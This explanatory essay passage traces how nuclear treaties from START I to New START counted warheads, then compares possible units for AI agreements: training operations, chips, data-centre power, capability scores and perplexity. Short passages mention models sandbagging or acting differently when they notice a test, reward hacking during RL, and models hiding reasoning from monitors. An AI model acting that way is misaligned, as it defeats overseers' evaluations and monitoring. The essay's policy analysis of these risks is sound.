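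The cuts would have come in two phases. Under Article I of the treaty, each side would first have gone down to between 3,800 and 4,250 attributed warheads, or fewer if it chose. The second phase would have lowered the range to between 3,000 and 3,500.

START II would also have banned heavy ICBMs and all ICBMs with more than one warhead. The official papers sent to the Senate with the treaty, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, single out multiple-warhead ICBMs as a threat. They also put START I's overall reductions at 30 to 40 percent, less than the "50 percent" of the negotiating years.

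Counting ICBM warheads would have been simple with one on every missile. But both countries wanted to keep some of their multiple-warhead missiles and remove the extra reentry vehicles, which START I's downloading rules restricted. A country could get credit for removing at most four warheads from a missile, so an SS-19 could go from six to two but not to one. START II would have let Russia remove five from as many as 105 SS-19s. It would also have lifted the overall ceiling of 1,250 removed warheads and the requirement to replace warhead platforms. Those rules had guarded against quick reloading, so START II would have lowered the count while leaving more empty warhead places that were easier to refill.

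START II never took effect. Russia's parliament approved it in 2000 with conditions linked to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia declared itself no longer bound in June 2002, just after the United States withdrew from that treaty. Some reference pages wrongly give a date for START II's entry into force.

### The Moscow Treaty

The Moscow Treaty, which Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed in May 2002, set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads but did not define how to count them.

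The United States counted only "operationally deployed" warheads, those on missiles or at bomber bases. A warhead moved from a missile to a depot no longer counted, but the United States could keep both the warhead and the empty place on the missile.

Russia objected that such reductions were too easy to reverse. It wanted rules closer to START I's, under which a side had to eliminate missiles and bombers to lower its count substantially. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* explains that the United States rejected any rule requiring this because it wanted to be able to return warheads to its forces if conditions changed.

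Whether the United States was complying depended on the counting method. It had 2,126 warheads in May 2009 by its own method, which was within the range, but 5,916 in July under START I's rules, well over twice the maximum.

START I's inspections could not establish how many warheads a missile actually carried, only that it carried no more than its attributed number. The American method also gave the Air Force a reason to move weapons away from bomber bases. Kristensen reported in 2010 that the Air Force had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage over the previous five years.

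### How New START counted missiles

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A third limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

Under Article III of New START, a missile's warhead count is the number of reentry vehicles "emplaced" on it, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that each reentry vehicle can carry only one warhead, so the missile count came to match physical objects. As under START I, a reentry vehicle counted whether or not it was nuclear, so inspectors did not have to tell nuclear and conventional warheads apart.

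Pifer, a former American diplomat, explains in *New START* (2010) that this rule suited the United States because the Navy was putting different numbers of warheads on different Trident IIs and planned to continue. A single number for every Trident II would have been too high for many of them.

The treaty also removed the other overcounts of START I's last years. Launchers without missiles counted as non-deployed, so a submarine in overhaul added no warheads. The four submarines the Navy had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles did not count, and neither did bombers converted to purely conventional roles.

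Under New START, several of START I's rules had lost their purpose. Whether a missile was a new type no longer affected its warhead count, so the argument over Russia's RS-24 would have mattered much less. Flight tests no longer determined the count either, and the two sides agreed to share data from at most five tests a year. The treaty also had no separate limits on heavy missiles, mobile missiles or throw-weight.

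Inspections became more important. Under New START, each side could make 18 a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The host first told the inspectors how many reentry vehicles were on each missile at the base, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted. START I had also allowed ten inspections of this kind, though Pifer expected New START to allow more than START I. Under New START, however, inspectors compared the missile with an exact declaration, so a Minuteman III with three reentry vehicles failed if the host had declared one.

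Ten inspections a year were enough to make large-scale cheating risky. Suppose a side had 700 missiles and hid one extra reentry vehicle on each of 100. If inspectors picked missiles at random, they would have a 79 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100 within a year. The extra warheads would have equaled about 6 percent of the limit.

### Why the bomber rule survived

Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers in peacetime, so a count of actual loads would have been zero for every bomber. Pifer writes that the negotiators therefore agreed on a "somewhat arbitrary" count of one warhead per bomber.

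American officials told Kristensen that the United States had wanted to count the actual number of bomber weapons, but Russia would not allow inspections of the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. This is consistent with the other explanation, because inspectors would have had to count the weapons in those bunkers.

As a result, a base with 22 B-52s counted as 22 warheads even if it had hundreds of weapons in storage. The same was true of the 36 bombers at Engels, a Russian base near Saratov. Kristensen applied the new rule to both countries' forces as they stood in early 2010:

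| | Actual warheads (estimate) | By New START's rules | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |

He asked why, if the number had to be arbitrary, the negotiators had not chosen ten, as START I did for American cruise-missile bombers, or 12, roughly the middle of what the bombers could carry. START II had already included an alternative in which inspectors would have examined the aircraft, so no one would have had to enter a bunker. Pifer points out that the new rule resembled START I's, which the United States had defended by arguing that slow bombers deserved a discount. By Kristensen's estimates, though, Russia now gained more from it.

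### The first New START count

The two governments published their first New START figures in 2011. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Kristensen worked out the breakdown of the American total of 1,800 warheads. The total covered 882 delivery vehicles, of which 450 were ICBMs and 288 were SLBMs. The other 144 had to be bombers, each counted as one warhead.

| United States, 2011 | Counted | Actual |
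|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 1,656 | 1,656 |
| Bombers | 144 | 300 or fewer (estimate) |
| **Total** | 1,800 | About 1,950 (estimate) |

The bomber figure combined an overcount with an undercount, as START I's had. It overcounted aircraft, because only about 60 of the 144 had nuclear missions and the rest counted because they still had some of the equipment for them. It undercounted weapons, because the bases held about 300, more than the total number of bombers.

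Overall, the count was about 150 warheads too low, whereas START I's count in January 2009 had been 3,374 too high. By this measure, counting actual loads was much more accurate.

Russia had 1,537 counted warheads, 1,461 on missiles and 76 for bombers. It was already below the limit of 1,550 seven years before the deadline.

The new total was more accurate, but the published data were less detailed. The governments released only six numbers, three for each country, while START I's public data had broken down the forces by type and location. Kristensen called this a possible step back in nuclear transparency. Outsiders could tell that Russia had 109 fewer deployed missiles and bombers than in its last START I total, but not which ones it had withdrawn.

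### Was it a 30 percent cut?

The State Department's fact sheet *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* puts the new warhead limit 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's and 74 percent below START I's. Those percentages are correct if measured from 2,200 and 6,000 warheads, but each of the three limits has its own counting rule.

New Paradigms Forum's critical essay *The "New START" Agreement* instead calculated the reduction from 1,700 warheads, the bottom of the Moscow Treaty range. A country starting at that level would have to remove only 150 warheads, or less than nine percent. The essay added that the country might not have to remove any because of the bomber rule.

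Kristensen supported the treaty but similarly argued that it lowered the limit without necessarily reducing the number of warheads. He estimated that the United States had 1,650 warheads under New START's counting rules and Russia had 1,740, so reaching the limit of 1,550 would have required cuts of 6 percent and 11 percent. Based on the first official figures, the United States had to cut 14 percent and Russia nothing.

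Pifer defended the larger figure, writing that New START would reduce the strategic warheads Russia could aim at the United States by more than 30 percent. He seems to have compared Russia's actual warheads, which he put at 2,600 to 2,700, with a limit that leaves out most bomber weapons. His case for verification is stronger, because the Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own, while New START let each side check what was on the other's missiles. Kristensen agreed that this was the treaty's main value.

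### The cost of counting actual loads

A Trident II with four reentry vehicles and four empty places counted as eight warheads under START I but as four under New START. A country could meet the new limit by moving warheads from missiles to storage, and the count would not include the resulting increase in upload potential. The United States made most of its reductions this way.

Pifer considered this an advantage. If Russia cheated, he wrote, the United States could increase its deployed warheads to perhaps more than 3,000 within months, about twice the limit. Kristensen was more concerned about the imbalance. In 2010 he thought Russia's missiles were nearly full, so Russia could have added few warheads in response.

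As a safeguard, New START included empty launchers in its ceiling of 800, which limited how many missiles a side could quickly bring into service, but it did not limit how many empty warhead places each missile had.

Russia's upload potential has since grown. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, written as New START expired in February 2026, analysts estimated what each country could add:

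| Force | Possible additional warheads |
|---|---|
| US ICBMs | Up to 400 |
| US submarine missiles | 800 to 900 in theory, 400 to 500 more realistically |
| US bombers | Up to 800 weapons available |
| Russian ICBMs | About 400 |
| Russian submarine missiles | 200 to 300 |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds |

Each of the 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs carries one warhead, though about half could carry three. Adding the extra warheads would take considerable labour and money while the programme to replace the missile is already late. The submarines could take on warheads faster, but they would have to return to port in turn, so loading them all would take many months. Their missiles carry four or five warheads on average and have room for eight. Planners would probably not fill every place, because a submarine with only full missiles could not carry out a small strike.

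Bombers would be the quickest to load. Crews could do it within days or weeks using weapons stored at their bases, at some risk of accidents and terrorist attack. These weapons differ from the empty places on missiles because many were at the bases all along and the count left them out.

Payne and Schneider, who favour a larger deployed force, give figures for missiles only in *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options* (2025). In their figures, the Trident force rises from about 960 warheads to 1,626 and the Minuteman force from 400 to 1,000. The combined increase of 1,266 is within the 1,200 to 1,300 that the other estimate gives as the theoretical maximum. The two estimates differ on how they divide the extra warheads between land and sea, but their totals are nearly the same.

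The United States could also reopen missile tubes. The Navy had disabled four on each of its 14 missile submarines to comply with New START. If it put a fully loaded missile in each of these 56 tubes, they would hold another 448 warheads. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen them starting in March 2026, although the work could take months or years.

In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office examined the cost of expanding American forces if New START expired. It found that a modest expansion could be quick and relatively inexpensive, because the United States could put stored warheads on existing missiles. Larger expansions could be very costly and take decades, because they would require new missiles, submarines and bombers. An adversary therefore has most reason to worry about the first few hundred extra warheads, which are the cheapest to add and would not appear in a count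 of actual loads until they were loaded.

Another weakness of counting actual loads was that it depended on inspectors. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States responded in kind. The State Department later judged that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. It had to rely on satellites and other remote means, which work well for counting silos but give only indirect evidence of warheads, so a breach of a few warheads would have been hard to establish without inspecting the missiles.

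### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and "modernized" one.

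Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding. A Russian spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the arms control analysts Lewis and Stein (2026) called it a reported "handshake deal" and saw little agreement on what should follow. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did, but neither side has inspectors to check the other's compliance.

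The talks did not get far. In August the newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

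Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

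Support for uploading, or putting more warheads on existing missiles, has grown in Washington. The Defense Department is reviewing its nuclear strategy, and five former officials, who served under presidents of both parties, have publicly recommended uploading. As Lewis and Stein summarize in *Let the Uploading Begin*, the officials argue that the United States needs enough warheads to cover Chinese targets as well as Russian ones, because China has a little over 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030. They also argue that industry cannot build new missiles fast enough, so the added warheads would have to go in the empty places on existing ones. Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, wrote on 28 October that the administration "would be right" to upload, which suggests that it had not yet decided to.

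Lewis and Stein doubt that the increase would end there. American planners might divide the extra warheads between Russia and China, but each country could treat the whole increase as a threat to itself and respond to all of it. In February, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned the Senate of a more immediate risk, that Russia could get ahead in a race to upload warheads if the United States began to expand its deployed force.

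The number of warheads the United States needs also depends on what it wants them to do. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that the requirement to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible has kept the American force large. The official leading the Pentagon review reportedly wants to give this aim less weight. If he succeeds, the association argues, new Chinese silos would no longer be a plausible reason to upload more warheads.

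### What a new agreement might count

The Trump administration wants a treaty to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out. In Geneva on 6 February, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called Russia's lead in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". In 2020, during Trump's first term, the United States had already offered a short extension of New START in return for new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, including short-range ones, but Russia refused.

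A limit on all warheads would close the largest gaps in the earlier counts. A stored bomb would count the same as a warhead on a missile, so neither side would need a special rule for bombers or gain anything by moving weapons into storage. But moving a warhead from storage onto a missile would not change the total, so the treaty would still need a separate ceiling on deployed warheads to prevent uploading.

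It would also need inspectors in storage sites, which Russia refused to allow in 2010. The Federation of American Scientists considers even ordinary inspections politically implausible for now. Its analysts favour an agreement that the parties could monitor with satellites, based on Morić and Korda's proposal. Satellites can count silos, submarine tubes and bombers, so the treaty would again mainly count delivery vehicles.

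Albertson (2026), writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposes a treaty between the United States and Russia that would focus on inspections and information sharing without limiting warhead numbers. Each side could deploy as many warheads as it liked, but the other would know how many there were. The two sides would still have to agree on what to report, including whether a missile with four warheads and four empty places counts as four or eight.

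## Choosing what to count in agreements on AI

The START I negotiators wanted to limit warheads but could see only launchers, so they counted launchers and agreed on how many warheads to attribute to each one. People who want to limit advanced AI by agreement have a similar problem, because they worry about dangerous capabilities, such as an AI model's ability to break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, or speed up the development of more powerful models. Satellites can't photograph these capabilities, and even developers discover some of them only after training a model. An agreement therefore has to count something else that outsiders can check and that rises and falls with the danger.

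Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Both stages run on specialised chips in data centres. An agreement could count the arithmetic operations used in training, the chips, the electricity they use, or the finished model's test scores. In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

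### Nuclear verification as a precedent

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how countries checked each other's compliance with nuclear treaties and what this implies for AI. Baker found no earlier research using nuclear arms control as a model for AI governance that had looked closely at verification. The study covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the American-Soviet limits (including START I) and the bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failures, but weaker predecessors did fail. For example, inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

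Baker applies this history to rules on training with large numbers of advanced chips, checked through mechanisms built into the chips. Baker concludes that the main difficulties could be reduced to ones that nuclear treaties managed if engineers developed an affordable way to check chips without exposing their owners' data and software, and if governments set up a limited verification system early, so that they could expand it quickly once they had the political will. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. They also told each other where their nuclear bases were, which suggests that countries could agree to disclose the locations of data centres.

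An undetected violation would not be on the record, so "no known major failures" is weaker evidence than it may seem. Baker also concentrates on checking compliance rather than choosing a unit, but does raise the problem of units in a footnote. It recommends updating any threshold on training computation, because better algorithms may let developers reach the same risky capability with less computation.

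Draft treaties followed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, produced a fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. It also cites several newer studies of verification, including one by Baker and four colleagues that describes six verification layers.

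### Operations used in training

The usual unit for training is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. The total for a training run is:

total operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip does 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The total is about 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

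Several laws already use this unit. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10<sup>26</sup>, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report. The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, lower threshold | 10<sup>22</sup> | Training needs approval and monitoring |
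| Draft treaty, upper threshold | 10<sup>24</sup> | Training is banned |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | The law presumes systemic risk and adds duties |
| California and New York | 10<sup>26</sup> | The model counts as a frontier model, which brings safety duties |

A developer can read the total number of calculations in a training run from its own records. An outsider who knows how many chips ran and for how long can estimate the total, but cannot see which calculations belonged to the run. A developer could also divide one long run into several short ones, so the count has to include all the training that goes into a model.

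Outside estimates of training computation can be far wrong. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and some took far less. These included models that had advanced the state of the art. McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimated the amount, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In an online discussion, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the figure includes the training after pretraining, and calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. A reply notes that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more. If so, the American threshold may still cover the strongest models while missing others close behind them.

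Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years and 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four, so Anthropic's tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress.

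The draft treaty's upper threshold also becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the limit. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studies these gains by comparing models' capabilities with the computation used to train them, then estimating how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better software. But the gains aren't steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. An agreement could lower its threshold every year by a formula,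 but no formula would predict a jump like that.

### Installed chips

Chips are easier to count than operations because they are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. Under their plan, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

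To use such a unit, the parties have to convert every other chip into H100s:

H100-equivalents = sum, over all types, of (number of chips × performance relative to an H100)

This calculation has the same form as START I's for missile warheads, and the parties would have to bargain just as much over relative performance. Suppose a new chip does arithmetic three times as fast as an H100, but its memory is only twice as fast. A thousand of these chips would count as 3,000 H100s by arithmetic and 2,000 by memory. The fairer figure depends on the work the chips do, because a chip with slow memory spends part of its time waiting for data.

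The draft's limits on chips and on operations seem to fit together reasonably well for now, although Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers only a best guess. At 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second each, roughly half an H100's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> and about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Less precise 8-bit arithmetic might halve the time. An unmonitored group of chips could therefore easily exceed the lower threshold without approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

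Scher and colleagues note that as algorithms improve, the size of cluster that needs monitoring shrinks by a factor of three each year. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. They expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, so their draft agreement also restricts research into better algorithms. They admit that such a restriction is controversial and normally a bad idea.

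An owner could try to get around the chip limit by linking chips at many sites. A hundred groups of 16 chips could in principle reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two weeks, although slow connections between the sites would make this take considerably longer. An agreement would have to count linked chips as one cluster, even if they are in different buildings.

### Data-centre power

Scher and colleagues list monitoring power consumption among the ways to find hidden chips. An agreement could also count power itself and cap each site's megawatts. Large data centres need substations and cooling equipment that satellites can see, and their electricity suppliers know how much power they draw.

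Power use is much better for detecting large sites than small ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four or five electric ovens, which nobody could pick out from a satellite.

A power reading also doesn't show whether the chips are training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI. A cap in megawatts would become outdated sooner than a cap in H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more calculations for the same electricity. Counting in H100-equivalents adjusts for that improvement, but neither unit adjusts for better algorithms. Power therefore looks more useful as a check on a country's declared chips than as the unit for the cap.

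### Measured capability

Test scores come closest to what people are worried about. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A limit based on such a score wouldn't weaken as algorithms improve, because it would apply to any model that reached the score, however little computation the model used. But developers might reach the limit sooner than expected. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, speeding up around April 2024.

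The main drawback is that testers need a finished or nearly finished model, and by then someone could steal it or use it in secret. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so an agreement has to stop training before they do.

Scores also depend on how people run the test. When Anthropic published scores on an internal version of the index, it had tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and a developer could deliberately make a model score badly.

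Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that to cheat in this last way, a company would have to lower its score either by making its product worse, which would hurt sales, or by lying about the result, which auditors would have a better chance of catching. This is a good argument about companies with paying customers, but it is much weaker for a secret government project, which has nothing to sell.

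### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November 2026 that AI developers compare their models by perplexity. Before each piece of text, a model gives every possible next piece a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

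If a model always gives the right answer a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better predictor has a lower loss and a lower perplexity.

Pachocki argues that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that the other techniques mainly harness it. Perplexity is also a practical measure because it sums up broad ability in one number, it keeps falling after models have mastered the usual tests, and developers can measure it before RL begins. Pachocki suggested that developers set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

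OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in a post a week later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post leaves out details an agreement would need: what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR also found that growth in capability index scores had not sped up nearly as much. The same drop in loss therefore does not always bring the same gain in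 capability.

Comparing companies is even harder because results depend on the data and on how each model divides text into pieces, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic's best released model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's has 0.761, yet their capability scores are close, at 179.4 and 176.4. The two losses are not on the same scale. This problem looks fixable, since Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts for testing every company's models.

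Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit.

One is that loss does not register gains from RL. 机器之心 gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
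| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters, using 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap on perplexity could cut the speed of progress by at most about half. The effect might well be smaller, since companies under a cap would put more effort into RL.

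Kaplan also objects that a developer could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. For example, the developer could change how it adjusts the model near the end of pretraining, or train the model partly for something other than predicting text. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and examine the data. Sometimes it might be unclear whether a company was cheating or had just chosen a different method.

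Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier RL, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. As evidence, Kaplan compared four models given the same later training. On a measure of misbehaviour where lower is better, the model with the weakest pretraining scored 3.19 and the one with the strongest scored 2.67.

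This evidence is thin, as Kaplan partly concedes. It covers four models from one company, and the best-behaved one was also the most likely to notice it was being tested. OpenAI has evidence for the opposite concern, that models with better pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan's other two objections are stronger.

The two companies' positions are fairly close. Pachocki had already written of "other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning while adding capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing some related figures, including how the company divides its computing power among uses. Independent evaluators working inside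 the company would check these figures.

### START I's rules applied to AI

Baker's comparison with nuclear treaties is about verification, and Scher and colleagues use those treaties as precedents for parts of their draft. The parallels below with START I's counting rules are extrapolations from the treaty, not proposals from either work.

A fixed number of H100-equivalents for each type of chip would work much like the warhead number START I assigned to each type of missile. Inspectors would count chips and multiply, without learning what each chip was doing. The rule suits chips better in one respect, because two chips of the same type have nearly the same capacity, while two Trident IIs could carry very different numbers of warheads. New types would need something like START I's 40 percent rule. Otherwise a manufacturer could use software to slow a chip down, have it counted at the lower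 speed and remove the limit later. The parties could count each new type at the highest speed anyone had measured, with a minimum based on a physical feature such as its memory.

START I counted a silo in full even if it was empty, and a count of installed chips would likewise include those that were switched off. A limit on training operations is closer to New START, which counted only the reentry vehicles actually on a missile, not the empty places. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for permitted training. The count of operations would cover only what those 10,000 do. If the country left the agreement, it could expand its training tenfold as soon as its engineers had reassigned the other chips.

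This is the AI version of upload potential, and it would probably be faster to use. Loading warheads onto a whole submarine fleet takes many months, while chips in a working data centre mostly need new instructions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place may make a breakout too quick for others to stop. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of today's AI.

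Larsen and colleagues describe a reserve that is even harder to count than empty silos. Under a cap on perplexity, researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them, and inspectors couldn't count those methods. If a company later broke the cap or the parties relaxed it, models could improve very quickly.

START I's discount for bombers is more of a warning, because it gave each side a reason to keep the weapons that counted for least. A discount for chips whose owners use them only to run finished models would do the same. Negotiators might want such a discount because running models seems less dangerous than training them and is hard to tell apart from it. But it would be easier to abuse than the bomber rule, since switching a chip from running models to training them is a change of software, while equipping a bomber with cruise missiles was a physical change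 that the other side might notice. RL also consists largely of running a model while it attempts tasks, so a generous discount could favour the kind of training that worries Kaplan.

A separate cap on the largest clusters, similar to START I's limit on heavy missiles, would make sense if the most dangerous models needed very large numbers of chips in one place. The cap would give developers a reason to build clusters just below the threshold, as the SS-19 sat just below the line for heavy missiles. START I partly addressed this problem by also capping total throw-weight. An AI agreement could cap each country's total H100-equivalents as well as the size of any one cluster.

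### Where the comparison fails

A trained model is a computer file, so someone who has one copy can make 100 more in minutes, whereas a country that wants 100 more warheads has to build them or take them out of storage. Limits on training don't restrict existing copies, and chips that are legal for running permitted models could also run a stolen one. Scher and colleagues therefore want an agreement before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, they write, inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be much more intrusive.

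Small violations would also matter more in an agreement on AI than they did under START I. START I's inspectors could easily miss a few overloaded missiles, but missing them did little harm. A single hidden training run might be enough to produce a dangerous model, so inspectors would need to monitor large sites continuously instead of sampling them.

The capability that a given number of operations can produce also changes over time. A warhead on an SS-18 was about as destructive in 2001 as in 1991, so START I could lower its ceilings in agreed steps over seven years. If the operations needed for a given AI capability keep falling threefold each year, a threshold would have to fall about 2,200-fold over seven years to keep covering the same capability. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would fall below 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The actual rate could be faster or slower, and the parties could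 not know it when they signed. START I's numbers for existing missiles worked because neither side could raise them afterwards. An AI agreement would need a standing body with the power to change its numbers, probably every year.
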